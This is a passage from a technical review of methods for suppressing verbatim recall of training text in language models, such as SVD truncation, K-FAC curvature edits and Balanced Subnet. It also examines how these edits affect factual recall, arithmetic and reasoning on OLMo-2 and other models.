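The weak directions to remove after fine-tuning were those of the update, which are not the weak directions of the finished matrix, so this result need not conflict with the BoolQ result. Suppose a matrix has singular values of up to 10, and fine-tuning raises one of them from 0.2 to 0.7 while changing the others by less than 0.1. That direction is the strongest in the update but still one of the weakest in the matrix. Truncating the finished matrix would therefore delete what the model had learned there, which truncating the update would keep.

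## Verbatim recall after singular directions are removed

The LASER and compression studies measured how well truncated models answered questions and predicted ordinary text, but not whether they could still recite their training data. Merullo and colleagues tested this in October 2025, and theirs is still the most direct test of whether deleting weak singular directions removes memorised text. They edited the 7-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open family of language models with public training data. They changed only MLP matrices and did not fine-tune the models afterwards, so any loss of recall comes from the edit.

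Plain SVD truncation cut the larger model's exact recall of training passages from 99.9% to 3.0%, but raised perplexity by 18%. It is unclear how many singular directions it removed. The K-FAC edit, which chooses which weights to delete by the curvature of the loss, reduced recall by about as much.

### Training passages and famous quotations

To find memorised passages, Merullo and colleagues took stretches of 112 tokens from Dolma, a large collection of mostly web text, and kept those where the model's top prediction was correct at each of the last 48 positions. Greedy decoding from the first 64 tokens should then produce the same 48 tokens, because each correct prediction keeps the model's next input identical to the original text. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,000 passages for the 7B model. They used half to choose settings and train a competing method, and held back the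 other half for testing.

A second test used 512 historical quotations. The model saw all but the last eight tokens of each quotation and had to supply the rest. Merullo and colleagues did not use the quotations for training or tuning, so this test shows whether an edit suppresses memorised text in general.

Eight tokens are much easier to recite correctly than 48. If a model had an independent 93% chance of still getting each token right after an edit, it would recite 56% of the eight-token quotations but only 3% of the 48-token passages. Comparing different edits on the same test is therefore fairer than comparing one edit's scores on the two tests.

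Some of the passages may not be memorised in any strong sense. Ten randomly chosen examples for the 7B model include a table of Spanish verbs, a list of HTML headings, two Bible verses and a run of evenly spaced numbers. A model could continue the numbers by following the pattern, and all the edited models continued them with small errors at most. Huang and colleagues found many such sequences among the rare texts that Pythia seemed to have memorised.

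### How much truncation removed

The best truncation settings for the 7B model were "pruning ratios" of 0.5% for the up and down projections and 50% for the gate projection, in layer 21 of 32. The paper does not specify whether the ratio is the share of directions removed or kept.

Each of these matrices has 4,096 directions. If the ratio is the share removed, the edit deleted roughly the 20 weakest directions from the up and down projections. If it is the share kept, the edit left only roughly the 20 strongest directions in those projections. Either way, it removed the weaker half of the directions in the gate projection.

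The word "pruning" suggests that the paper reports the share of directions removed, but the damage to the model suggests that it reports the share kept. Sharma and colleagues cut one of GPT-J's up projections to 1% of its rank, and perplexity rose by only 4%, so deleting 20 weak directions from two matrices and half of those in a third seems unlikely to raise it by 18%. This is only weak evidence, because the two studies used different models and texts.

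What the experiment shows about weak directions depends on how much the truncation removed. If it removed only the weakest 0.5% of directions from two matrices and the weaker half from the third, the result is good evidence that recitation depends on the weaker part of the spectrum. If it kept only 0.5%, it almost disabled the layer's MLP, and recall could have depended on directions of any strength.

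### The K-FAC edit

The K-FAC edit needs ordinary training text but no list of passages to forget. For each matrix $W$, it works as follows:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model to estimate the two K-FAC factors, $A$ for the matrix's inputs and $G$ for the gradients at its output.
2. Find the eigenvectors of both. Let $u_i$ be an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$.
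3. Rotate the weights into this basis: $C = U_G^{\top} W U_A$. The entry $C_{ij}$ is the amount of the pattern $u_i v_j^{\top}$ that the matrix contains.
4. Rank the patterns by estimated curvature, $\lambda_i \mu_j$. Keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the other entries of $C$ to zero.
5. Rotate back: $W' = U_G (C \odot M) U_A^{\top}$, where $M$ has a 1 for each pattern kept and a 0 for each pattern deleted, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry.

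Without the deletions in step 4, the last step would return the original matrix.

Suppose the eigenvalues of $G$ are 8 and 2, and those of $A$ are 6 and 4. The four patterns then have curvatures of 48, 32, 12 and 8, which add up to 100. To keep at least 60% of the total, the edit keeps the first two patterns and deletes the others.

The edit doesn't account for how much of each pattern the matrix contains. If the pattern with curvature 12 has a coefficient of 3 and the pattern with curvature 48 has a coefficient of 1, deleting the first should raise the loss by about 12 × 3²/2 = 54, and deleting the second should raise it by only about 24. Haink likewise found that the importance of a direction depends on both its curvature and how closely the weights align with it. But a rule that also counted the coefficients might be worse at removing memorised text, because a large coefficient on a pattern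 that few texts use is what one would expect if the model had stored something specific there.

In the two-by-two example, both surviving patterns share the same output direction, so the edited matrix has rank one. Merullo and colleagues say their edited matrices keep full rank, but the method does not guarantee this.

For the 7B model, they edited the up and gate projections of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the estimated curvature. They chose these settings by trying thresholds from 60% to 90% on various layers, up to three at a time. The best threshold was the lowest they tried, so an even lower one might have worked better.

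### Balanced Subnet

The third edit, Balanced Subnet, learns which individual weights to delete. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues introduced it in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (2024), which compares it with 16 other methods. The user supplies passages for the model to forget and ordinary text for it to keep predicting well. The method trains a mask of ones and zeros over the weights to find a small set of deletions that raises the loss on the passages while keeping it low on the ordinary text.

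Without the second requirement, the method cut recall in Pythia 6.9B from 89.3% to 3.2% but raised perplexity from 19.46 to 29.41. With it, recall fell to 6.5% and perplexity rose only to 22.73. Training the mask took less than four minutes. A different method that searches for the responsible weights one after another reduced recall to 1.4%, but took ten hours and raised perplexity to 34.57.

Sakarvadia and colleagues also tested a training penalty on large singular values. A small language model trained on data with some deliberately corrupted passages memorised 13% of those passages without the penalty and 17% with it. Shrinking the strongest directions during training therefore did not prevent memorisation. This result is compatible with memorised text lying in weaker directions, though the model could also have adapted to the penalty in other ways.

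### Results for the 7B model

The table shows the share of passages and quotations that the model recited before and after each edit to its weights. A near match to an eight-token quotation can differ from it by up to two edits.

| Edit | Passages, exact | Passages, near match | Quotations, exact | Quotations, near match | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 19.04 |
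| SVD truncation | 3.0% | 6.8% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 22.49 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 8.8% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 22.84 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 11.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 23.59 |

Truncation and the K-FAC edit are practically tied on exact recall. The gap between 3.0% and 3.4% is two of the 500 test passages (15 versus 17), and the gap on the quotations is about seven out of 512. The K-FAC edit has a clearer advantage on near matches of quotations, where the gap is about 34.

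Balanced Subnet suppressed the passages nearly as well but left most of the quotations intact. It had been trained on passages like those in the first test but not on the quotations, so it seems to have learned to suppress a particular kind of text. The other two edits suppressed the quotations much better without using any examples of them.

The passage test may not have been independent of training. The paper describes separate halves for training and testing. But *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where Merullo and colleagues did the work, describes the test passages as ones that both Balanced Subnet and the K-FAC edit had trained on. The quotations are the safer test because, in both accounts, neither method trained on them.

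Given the opening of a memorised passage, the model edited with Balanced Subnet often repeats the word "measure" over and over, while the models edited by truncation or K-FAC usually write a plausible but different continuation. Merullo and colleagues noticed two odd continuations among the truncated model's samples and suggest that this model may need further training to recover its full fluency.

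The edited models still recall some famous text. All three continue the preamble to the US Constitution correctly for at least the first few words. The truncated model also continues the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book. The K-FAC model inserts "London" after "Privet Drive", which would count as a failure of exact recall, and then continues with the original wording.

### Whether the loss of recall is just general damage

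Perplexity rose by 18% after truncation, 20% after the K-FAC edit and 24% after Balanced Subnet. These are large increases for edits to so few matrices. AA-SVD, one of the better compression methods, raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text by 21% while removing a fifth of the whole model. Any edit that raises perplexity this much might also prevent exact recitation, since one wrong token in 48 is enough.

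Balanced Subnet raised perplexity the most but left 60% of the quotations intact, so a rise of this size does not automatically destroy recall. This is only a rough check, because the methods do different kinds of damage. Merullo and colleagues also compared each edited model's ten most likely next tokens with the original model's, using a score on which 1 means identical rankings. Balanced Subnet scored 0.97, and the other two edits scored 0.91. Balanced Subnet's higher perplexity may therefore come from severe failures on a small share of the text, with most predictions hardly changed.

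A better control, which Merullo and colleagues do not report, would delete randomly chosen directions from the same matrices until perplexity rose by 18%, then measure recall. They also do not report the effect of removing the whole MLP from layer 21, which would be informative, especially if truncation kept only 0.5% of the directions in two of its matrices.

Merullo and colleagues also used known memorised passages to decide which layers to edit and how severely, as Goodfire acknowledges in its summary. The K-FAC edit doesn't train on those passages, but someone with no examples of memorised text would not know which settings to use. The researchers hope that understanding the method better will let people choose layers without such examples.

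### Results for the 1B model

Truncation did less well on the smaller model. All three edits cut exact recall of the passages from 98.5% to about 3%, which is about four passages, since there were only 125 in the test set. On the quotations, exact recall fell from 98.5% to 39.6% with truncation, 27.7% with the K-FAC edit and 57.0% with Balanced Subnet.

Truncation and the K-FAC edit differ by about 79 of 664 quotations, far too many to be due to chance. The K-FAC edit also had slightly lower perplexity than truncation, 26.53 compared with 26.94. Balanced Subnet had the lowest perplexity of the edited models, at 25.41, while the original model had 23.19. The near tie between truncation and the K-FAC edit at 7B may therefore be specific to that model or to the chosen settings. This is harder to judge because the paper does not list the 1B settings.

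### Why truncation nearly matches the K-FAC edit at 7B

Before editing the models, Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly memorised and ordinary text activated different directions in the K-FAC basis. At the input to the MLP in layer 22 of the 7B model, the top tenth of the directions responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text, while the bottom half responded 23% more strongly to memorised text. The directions in between followed the same trend.

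The singular directions showed no such order. They separated memorised from ordinary text in the last layer and, for the gate projection only, around layer 20. In the last layer, the strongest tenth of directions responded 26% more to memorised text, the opposite of what the weak-direction idea predicts. Truncating that layer would therefore keep the directions that memorised text activates most.

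Merullo and colleagues suggest that truncation works because the strong singular directions happen to align with the top eigenvectors of $A$. They did not test this, although a test would only require comparing the singular vectors with eigenvectors they had already computed.

Evidence from other models partly supports the suggestion. Haink found a related overlap in small image classifiers. But in Llama 3.1 8B's gate and up projections, Staats and colleagues found that the weakest singular directions match natural axes of the inputs as closely as the strongest ones do. Even perfect alignment with $A$ would cover only the input side, since the K-FAC edit also uses the gradients at the output.

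A simpler explanation is the choice of layer. The best truncation cut the gate projection by half in layer 21, close to where the gate projection did separate memorised from ordinary text. The search may have found one of the few places where singular directions help separate them. If so, truncation could match the K-FAC edit even if the two bases don't align in general.

Truncation may also need little selectivity to succeed, as the experiment with false image labels suggested.

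### Shifted prompts and further training

An edited model may fail to recite a passage when given one prompt but still recite it when given another. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested for this by moving the start of the prompt forward, moving its end up to 20 tokens further into the passage, or replacing words with similar ones. They made about 1,000 variants for each passage and recorded the longest correct continuation the model produced from any of them.

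They applied the tests to GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, after using three earlier methods to make it forget passages. Gradient ascent trains the model to raise its loss on those passages, sparse fine-tuning changes only selected weights, and neuron pruning removes selected MLP units. Merullo and colleagues later used the shifted prompts on OLMo-2. The table gives the average number of correct tokens in a row, out of 50 for GPT-Neo and 48 for OLMo-2.

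| Method | Model | Original prompt | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | GPT-Neo | 19 | 35 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | GPT-Neo | 23 | 36 |
| Neuron pruning | GPT-Neo | 4 | 14 |
| Balanced Subnet | OLMo-2 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| K-FAC edit | OLMo-2 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| SVD truncation | OLMo-2 | 6.3 | 12.8 |

Merullo and colleagues conclude that their edits are more robust than the earlier methods because recall rose by fewer tokens. But recall still doubled, a larger proportional rise than for gradient ascent or sparse fine-tuning. A direct comparison is also unreliable because the models and passages differed. The safer conclusion is that the edited OLMo-2 models can usually produce a few more words of a passage when the prompt changes, but rarely all of it.

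Part of the increase is not evidence of memorisation, because the best result from many prompts will nearly always be better than the result from one. A model can also predict some tokens without having seen the passage. When Huang and colleagues examined passages that a Pythia model recited, a copy that had never trained on those passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens.

Further training might also restore recall. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed any memories, and they cite earlier work in which suppressed material returned after additional tuning, but they did not test this for their own edits. Training on other text can have the opposite effect. After five more passes through the uncorrupted training data, the small language model of Sakarvadia and colleagues no longer recalled the corrupted passages. The outcome probably depends on whether the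 new text resembles what the edit removed.

### Attempts to repeat or extend the work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the OLMo-2 results. In *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, omrifahn describes a plan to repeat the 1B experiment but reports no results. omrifahn has to guess which layers to edit, and picks 11 to 13 by scaling down from the larger model. The plan also uses a model from the earlier OLMo series instead of OLMo-2, so even a successful run would not be an exact replication. omrifahn also proposes multiplying each pattern's curvature by the square of its coefficient, which would test whether ignoring the coefficients helps or hurts.

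In the closest published follow-up, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) used networks small enough that they could compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, which avoids the distortions of K-FAC. In one experiment, they added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the CIFAR-10 photographs and trained an image classifier until it classified every training image correctly. Keeping only the 45 directions of highest curvature in the first layer left accuracy on real photographs near its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. In the last layer, no choice of directions separated accuracy on the photographs from accuracy on the noise images.

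The result also depended on the data used to measure curvature. In a classifier trained with 10% false labels, Bernstein and colleagues could separate true from false labels in a late layer if they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images. Including the mislabelled images weakened the separation. The separation largely disappeared when they edited all the layers together.

Measuring curvature could be a problem for language models, because nobody has a complete list of memorised passages to exclude from the sample. Merullo and colleagues used a general sample of training text. If memorised passages are rare in such a sample, the directions used to recite them should still have low curvature. But if the sample contains many copies of the same licence or web template, the directions used to recite that text might have high curvature, and the edit would then keep those directions.

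Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. The models first learned to solve new problems and later overfitted to the ones in their training set. Keeping only the high-curvature directions of an MLP layer recovered about half of the performance on new problems that the models had lost to overfitting. The same edit to an attention layer only reduced performance. These experiments support the curvature argument in several settings, but they are not evidence for truncation by singular value.

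### Locating memorised text in other parts of the model

Other researchers have looked for memorised text in individual weights, MLP units and attention heads, but Huang and colleagues doubt that it has a separate location. They trained two copies of a small Pythia model from the same starting point and added new passages to the training data of only one. They then transplanted internal vectors from that copy into the other. A transplant could make the other copy produce the next token of a passage, but almost never the next four.

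In most layers, more than half of the successful transplants still worked when the second model used its own weights for that layer's computation. Those weights had never been trained on the passage, so the first model must have been reciting partly with general language skills. In a few early layers, the figure was only about 30%, so these layers are the most likely to hold information specific to the passages.

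Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, also point to early layers. They used saved copies of Pythia models to estimate how much each weight would help the model learn a passage each time it appeared in training. They then set the finished model's most influential weights to zero, except those in the embeddings, where deletions harmed the whole model.

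In Pythia 1B, deleting the top-ranked 0.0002 of the weights nearly eliminated recall, even when the ranking used only the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. With scores from later in training, a tenth as many deletions were enough. If these figures are fractions, they correspond to roughly 200,000 and 20,000 weights, but the paper also refers to percentages, which would make both counts a hundred times smaller. Deleting the smaller number of weights raised the loss on other text by less than 0.1, increasing perplexity by at most about 11%.

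This edit changes far fewer weights than truncation, but its test was easier because Eichin and colleagues chose the weights using the same 64 memorised sequences on which they tested recall. Balanced Subnet also did well on the kind of text it was trained on but left most of the quotations intact, so a fair comparison would need a test on unseen sequences.

Their analysis of training also partly supports the theory that memorised items occupy private directions. For memorised sequences that occurred at most five times in the training data, the gradients were nearly at right angles to the updates from other text, as the theory requires. For sequences that occurred more often, updates from other text tended to undo what the model had learned, so it needed repeated exposure to keep them. Heavily repeated text therefore seems to share directions with other material.

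Most of the influential weights were in attention layers. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head could stop recall. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning redundant attention heads suppresses recitation in Pythia and GPT-2 XL. Merullo and colleagues got a similar effect by editing only MLP matrices about three quarters of the way through the model.

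These findings are compatible because reciting a passage requires many parts of the model to work together. Disabling a head that detects the cue could stop the recitation, and so could damaging an MLP that supplies the next word, but neither edit would show that the part it changed had stored the passage. Likewise, deleting singular directions could interrupt recall even if most of the stored information were elsewhere.

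Exact recall is also sensitive to very small changes. Eichin and colleagues failed to reproduce 10% to 20% of the sequences that earlier researchers had listed as memorised by the same Pythia models. They attribute the mismatches, which involved only a few tokens, to small numerical differences in hardware and software. An edit that stops a model from reproducing a sequence exactly may therefore leave most of the memory in place.

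For this reason, some researchers test other continuations besides the greedy one. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) adjust a few of the vectors that individual MLP units add to the model's residual stream. The edits are meant to stop the units from promoting the next word of a known passage, while changing their effect on other words as little as possible. They then generate 21 continuations using greedy decoding, beam search (which follows several likely continuations at once) and random sampling.

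Hakimi and colleagues tested their method on 634 passages that the original OLMo-7B could closely reproduce. After at most five vector changes per passage, 24% were still recoverable in at least one of 21 attempts. The closest earlier method left 32% recoverable and needed about 75 times as many changes. Hakimi and colleagues had used 240 of the passages while developing their method, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. Merullo and colleagues used only greedy decoding, and their 3% might be higher under a test like this.

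Developers can also try to prevent memorisation during training. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters trained with "Goldfish loss", which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model does not learn to predict every word of a passage. To test this, the developers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg books into the training data up to 128 times. With prompts of 50 to 5,000 tokens, recall of these passages was no higher than for books that were not in the training data.

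## Facts, arithmetic and logic after memorised text is suppressed

Editing a language model to stop it reciting its training text may also damage other abilities. The K-FAC edit deleted low-curvature weight patterns from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, which cut the model's exact recall of training passages to 3.4%. Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited model's other abilities on standard benchmarks and a generated set of two-digit sums. The table gives its scores as a share of the original model's.

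| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy maths | 66–74% |
| Memorised text | 3–16% |

These figures apply only to the K-FAC edit. Merullo and colleagues do not report task scores for the model they edited by SVD truncation, although truncation suppressed recall about as well as K-FAC did. The closest evidence on how truncation affects task performance comes from LASER and compressed models.

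### Individual scores

The next table gives some of the accuracies that these ranges summarise, along with the results for Balanced Subnet, the method that learns which individual weights to delete.

| Test | Original | K-FAC edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (27 varied reasoning tasks) | 49.9% | 47.5% | 46.3% |
| TriviaQA, source supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
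| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA (facts, from memory) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| OpenBookQA (school science), no source | 80.4% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, maths questions | 23.4% | 15.8% | 22.6% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

TriviaQA gives the most direct comparison, because the model answers trivia questions both with and without a relevant Wikipedia page. After the K-FAC edit, its score fell 13 points without the page but only 4 with it. The edited model can still understand a question and produce a name, so most of the loss must be in retrieving the fact from memory.

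General damage does not explain the pattern. Balanced Subnet raised perplexity more than the K-FAC edit did, yet it kept 98% of the original score on TriviaQA questions answered from memory and 90% of the GSM8K score. It did more harm on two other tasks, where the K-FAC edit changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Accuracy at sorting words fell from 13.6% to 0.4%, and accuracy at judging whether statements about sport are plausible fell from 84.0% to 66.4%.

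The edited model lost some kinds of knowledge more than others. Its score on OpenBookQA, which requires some knowledge of science, hardly changed even without the source. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering many subjects, accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 33.1% in history and from 18.8% to 17.5% in law. These tests are multiple-choice, whereas TriviaQA and PopQA require the model to give a specific name. A weakened memory may be enough to recognise an answer but not to produce it. The multiple-choice questions may also involve better-known facts.

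The results for logic are less reassuring than the range of 95–106% suggests. Three of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks ask the model to track three, five or seven objects as people swap them. The original model scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2%, and guessing would give 33%, 20% and 14%. The edited model also scored close to these levels, but this is weak evidence that the edit preserved logic, because the original model could barely do these tasks.

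The rise on Boolean expressions is only 12 questions out of 250, which could be chance. Merullo and colleagues illustrate it with the expression "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The original model miscopied "and" as "or" and answered "True". The edited model copied "and" correctly and answered "False", but it applied the operations in the wrong order and evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. Neither mistake affected the answer, so the example is poor evidence of better reasoning.

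Even so, the edit clearly harmed arithmetic more than most other reasoning. Two tasks, multistep arithmetic and object counting, account for about 60% of the net fall on BIG-Bench Hard. Scores on the other 25 tasks fell by an average of one point.

### The sheep problem

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The question is how many they have together. The original model works out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, then adds 20, 80 and 160 to get 260. The edited model writes the same solution word for word until the last sum, where it gets 220.

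The edited model interpreted the problem and chose the steps correctly, and it got both multiplications right. Goodfire concludes from this and similar examples that arithmetic errors cause most of the drop in maths benchmark scores. Merullo and colleagues caution that other solutions differ more from the originals.

A modest rate of arithmetic errors would be enough to explain the fall on GSM8K. Suppose a typical problem takes three calculations, and the edited model has an independent 87% chance of correctly doing each one that the original model got right. It would then solve about 66% of the problems that the original solved, which matches the GSM8K result. Letting a calculator fill in every result as the edited model writes its solution would test this explanation. If only the arithmetic is damaged, the score should return to at least its original level.

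Results in other subjects also suggest that the edit harms calculation. On MMLU-Pro, the edited model kept 68% of its original score in maths, 74% in chemistry and 78% in business. Its computer science score was almost unchanged (26.3%, compared with 26.1%). The 68% figure understates the loss in maths, because most questions have ten options and guessing would score about 10%. The model's margin over guessing in maths fell from about 13 percentage points to 6.

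### Memorised sums or narrowly used directions

Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations. A 7B model may have memorised many sums as separate facts, much as people memorise multiplication tables, or it may calculate by a general method that depends on directions few other tasks use. In either case, the relevant weights would have low average curvature because most text contains no arithmetic, so the edit would delete them.

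Measurements of the model's internal activity show that arithmetic uses the affected directions. Relative to ordinary text, two-digit sums activated the low-curvature half of the directions more strongly than the top tenth. Relative to memorised text, OpenBookQA questions with the relevant fact supplied activated the top tenth more strongly than the low-curvature half. Memorised text activated the low-curvature half about 1.6 times as strongly as these questions did. This difference helps explain why the edit damaged arithmetic more than OpenBookQA, but it would exist under either explanation.

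Two-digit sums can't show whether the model recalls answers or calculates them, because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and a large training corpus could easily contain them all. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and OLMo-2's training data is public, so an experimenter could choose four-digit sums that do not appear in it. If the original model gets these right and the edited model gets them wrong, the original cannot have stored each sum whole. It could still be combining memorised results for single digits, which would involve both recall and calculation.

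Retraining could also test whether the edit removed separately memorised sums or damaged a shared method of addition. The experimenter could train the edited model on half of the two-digit sums and test it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half should improve if the edit damaged a shared method, but change little if the sums are separate memories. The training would have to be brief, since a longer run might teach the model a new method.

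The errors may also help show whether the model was recalling answers or calculating them. A failed lookup could produce any familiar number, whereas damage to one part of a method might repeatedly affect the same digit. The wrong answer to the sheep problem, 220, is wrong only in the tens digit, but one example is not enough to show such a pattern.

Earlier research gives some support to both explanations. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models add numbers using trigonometry, while Nikankin and colleagues (2025) describe arithmetic in these models as a "bag of heuristics". Merullo and colleagues cite both papers and accept that a low-curvature direction may hold precise, sophisticated structure rather than memorised data.

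*CurvDelta* (2026) shows that models can learn mathematics in low-curvature directions. It uses K-FAC to find these directions in a pretrained model and restricts fine-tuning to them. On mathematical reasoning and code generation, this balanced learning the new task with keeping old abilities better than competing methods did. The result makes it more plausible that a general method of calculation could lie in low-curvature directions, but it does not show that ordinary pretraining puts one there.

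### Why rare facts gained in one experiment and suffered in another

LASER, which truncates a single matrix, improved GPT-J's answers most on facts that were rare in its training data. The K-FAC edit instead lowered OLMo-2's overall accuracy from 74.9% to 64.4% when Merullo and colleagues tested it on 26 kinds of factual relation. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city or a band's lead singer changed by only a few points.

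The two studies measured rarity differently. Sharma and colleagues searched GPT-J's training data for each fact. Merullo and colleagues ranked whole relations, using earlier results on how readily a previous OLMo model, trained on different data, formed a simple linear representation of each one. They say this corresponds only roughly to frequency. Relations also differ in other ways, such as how often their answers change. Companies replace their chief executives, so the training text may name several for the same company, while a country's largest city rarely changes.

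The conflict is probably due in part to how the researchers chose their edits. Sharma and colleagues picked the truncation that most improved factual answers, while Merullo and colleagues picked an edit that suppressed recitation without doing too much general damage. Truncating GPT-J's early layers made its answers worse, so LASER's gains on rare facts are not typical of truncation.

The two edits also changed different layers. LASER's best edit for these questions was in GPT-J's last layer, where the MLP may mostly promote common words such as "the". The K-FAC edit was in layers 23 to 25 of 32, which may do more to retrieve facts. If GPT-J's last layer is like OLMo-2's, where memorised text activates the strongest singular directions most, then LASER, which keeps those directions, may have left the facts stored there largely intact.

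The choice of basis should also matter, because the K-FAC edit is likely to delete a direction that the model uses only for a rare fact, while truncation will keep it if its singular value is large enough. LASER's gains are therefore evidence against the growth argument, under which rarely supported facts end up in weak directions, but not against the curvature argument.

Another difference is whether the model could already give the answer. LASER's gains come from questions that GPT-J originally got wrong, while the K-FAC edit's losses come from facts that OLMo-2 originally got right. The same weakening of a stored fact can have opposite effects in these two cases:

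| Candidate answer | Nearly retrieved: before → after | Already retrieved: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 4 → 3 | 4 → 3 |
| "the" | 5 → 2 | 1 → 0 |
| Wrong name | 2 → 2 | 3.5 → 3.5 |

In this invented example, each edit lowers the correct name's score by one point. In the first case, it lowers the score of "the" by more, so the correct name moves into first place. In the second case, "the" was never close to first place, and a wrong name ends up scoring higher than the correct one.

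The evidence from GPT-J fits the first case well, since its wrong answers were often common words. Part of the analysis of rare facts counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's ten most likely tokens, so it includes facts that the model ranks highly but does not give as its answer. The "Spain" example from Chen and colleagues, where a better prompt worked without truncation, also involved a fact that the model could nearly retrieve.

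But this can't be the whole explanation. According to Sharma and colleagues, the set of questions that GPT-J answered correctly only grew as they truncated more of the matrix. If so, LASER did not make the model lose facts it could already retrieve, so the choice of layer or basis must also have mattered.

GPT-J's weakness probably exaggerated the gains from LASER. Without LASER, Llama 2 7B answered far more CounterFact questions correctly than GPT-J did, and LASER helped it much less. A stronger model already retrieves more of the facts it has stored, so LASER has fewer left to recover and could make the model lose more of those it already retrieves.

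To resolve the conflict, a researcher could apply both edits to the same layers of OLMo-2 and test both edited models on the same facts, recording how often each fact appears in the training data and how likely the original model was to answer correctly. If truncation also damages rare facts that the original model could retrieve, the two studies conflict mainly because they examined different facts. If only the K-FAC edit damages them, the choice of basis affects whether those facts survive.

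For now, using the K-FAC edit to suppress recitation is likely to remove some rare facts as well. Bernstein and colleagues note that this type of edit cannot target individual items. It removes directions that few texts use, and both a copyrighted paragraph and an obscure but useful fact may depend on them.

### Facts and reasoning in compressed models

Pruning was already known to damage factual recall before the K-FAC experiment. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, pruned individual weights from Vicuna, a family of chatbots built on LLaMA, without retraining. They counted a pruned model as a match for the original if it lost no more than 5% of its score. When the models answered factual questions from memory, several pruning methods met this standard with 20–25% of the weights removed, but none did at 30–35%. When the prompt contained documents with the answers, the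 models still did well with at least half of the weights removed. Perplexity hardly changed until 45–60% of the weights were removed, so it did not reveal the earlier loss of factual recall.

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) separated the two abilities more carefully. They pruned models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and measured how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value.

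| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Questions from memory | 30–40% |
| Questions with supporting evidence | 50–60% |
| Learning a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Questions whose evidence contradicts the real answer | 70% |

In the last task, the model must give the made-up answer in the prompt instead of the one it learned in training. Pruning may make this easier in one respect, because a model that has lost the real answer has less to override. The result for learning from examples is better evidence that reasoning from the prompt survives, because the rule is new and the model has no stored answer for it.

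Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared unpruned models of different sizes, each trained separately. Smaller models knew fewer facts but were nearly as good at using information in the prompt. Facts therefore seem to need more parameters than reasoning from a prompt does. Pruning could damage facts first even if they were spread evenly through the weights, so losing them early does not show that they are stored in the small weights.

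This is relevant to AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's proposal, which Goodfire quotes, to remove some of a model's knowledge and keep its "cognitive core". Training a smaller model might achieve much of this without editing weights.

Pruning and the K-FAC edit do the most damage in different subjects. Jaiswal and colleagues found that pruning lowered scores on MMLU, an easier relative of MMLU-Pro, more in the humanities and social sciences than in science and maths. After the K-FAC edit, maths and chemistry were among the worst affected subjects, while history and law suffered little. The models and tests differ, but not every kind of deletion seems to harm arithmetic especially badly.

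Studies of low-rank compression give less support to a division between facts and reasoning. In *Beyond Variance*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) compressed Mistral-7B by applying SVD to its activations instead of its weights and keeping the half of the directions along which the activations vary most. They also tested a method that chooses directions using gradients.

| Test | Original | SVD of activations | Gradient-based method |
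|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 62.3% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| LAMA (facts, fill in the blank) | 54.1% | 42.8% | 50.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 49.8% | 41.2% | 45.5% |

Shihab and colleagues conclude that SVD discards factual knowledge in particular, because facts lie in directions where activations vary little but the loss is sensitive. In their results, however, reasoning suffered almost as much as facts, unlike in the K-FAC experiment. With SVD, the model kept 83% of its score on MMLU, 79% on LAMA and 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. With the gradient-based method, it kept 91–93% on all three.

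Truncating the weights of an entire model damages it too much to reveal any such division. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) reports LLaMA-7B's scores on six multiple-choice tests after plain truncation removed 20% of its parameters. No score was more than about 4 points above chance.

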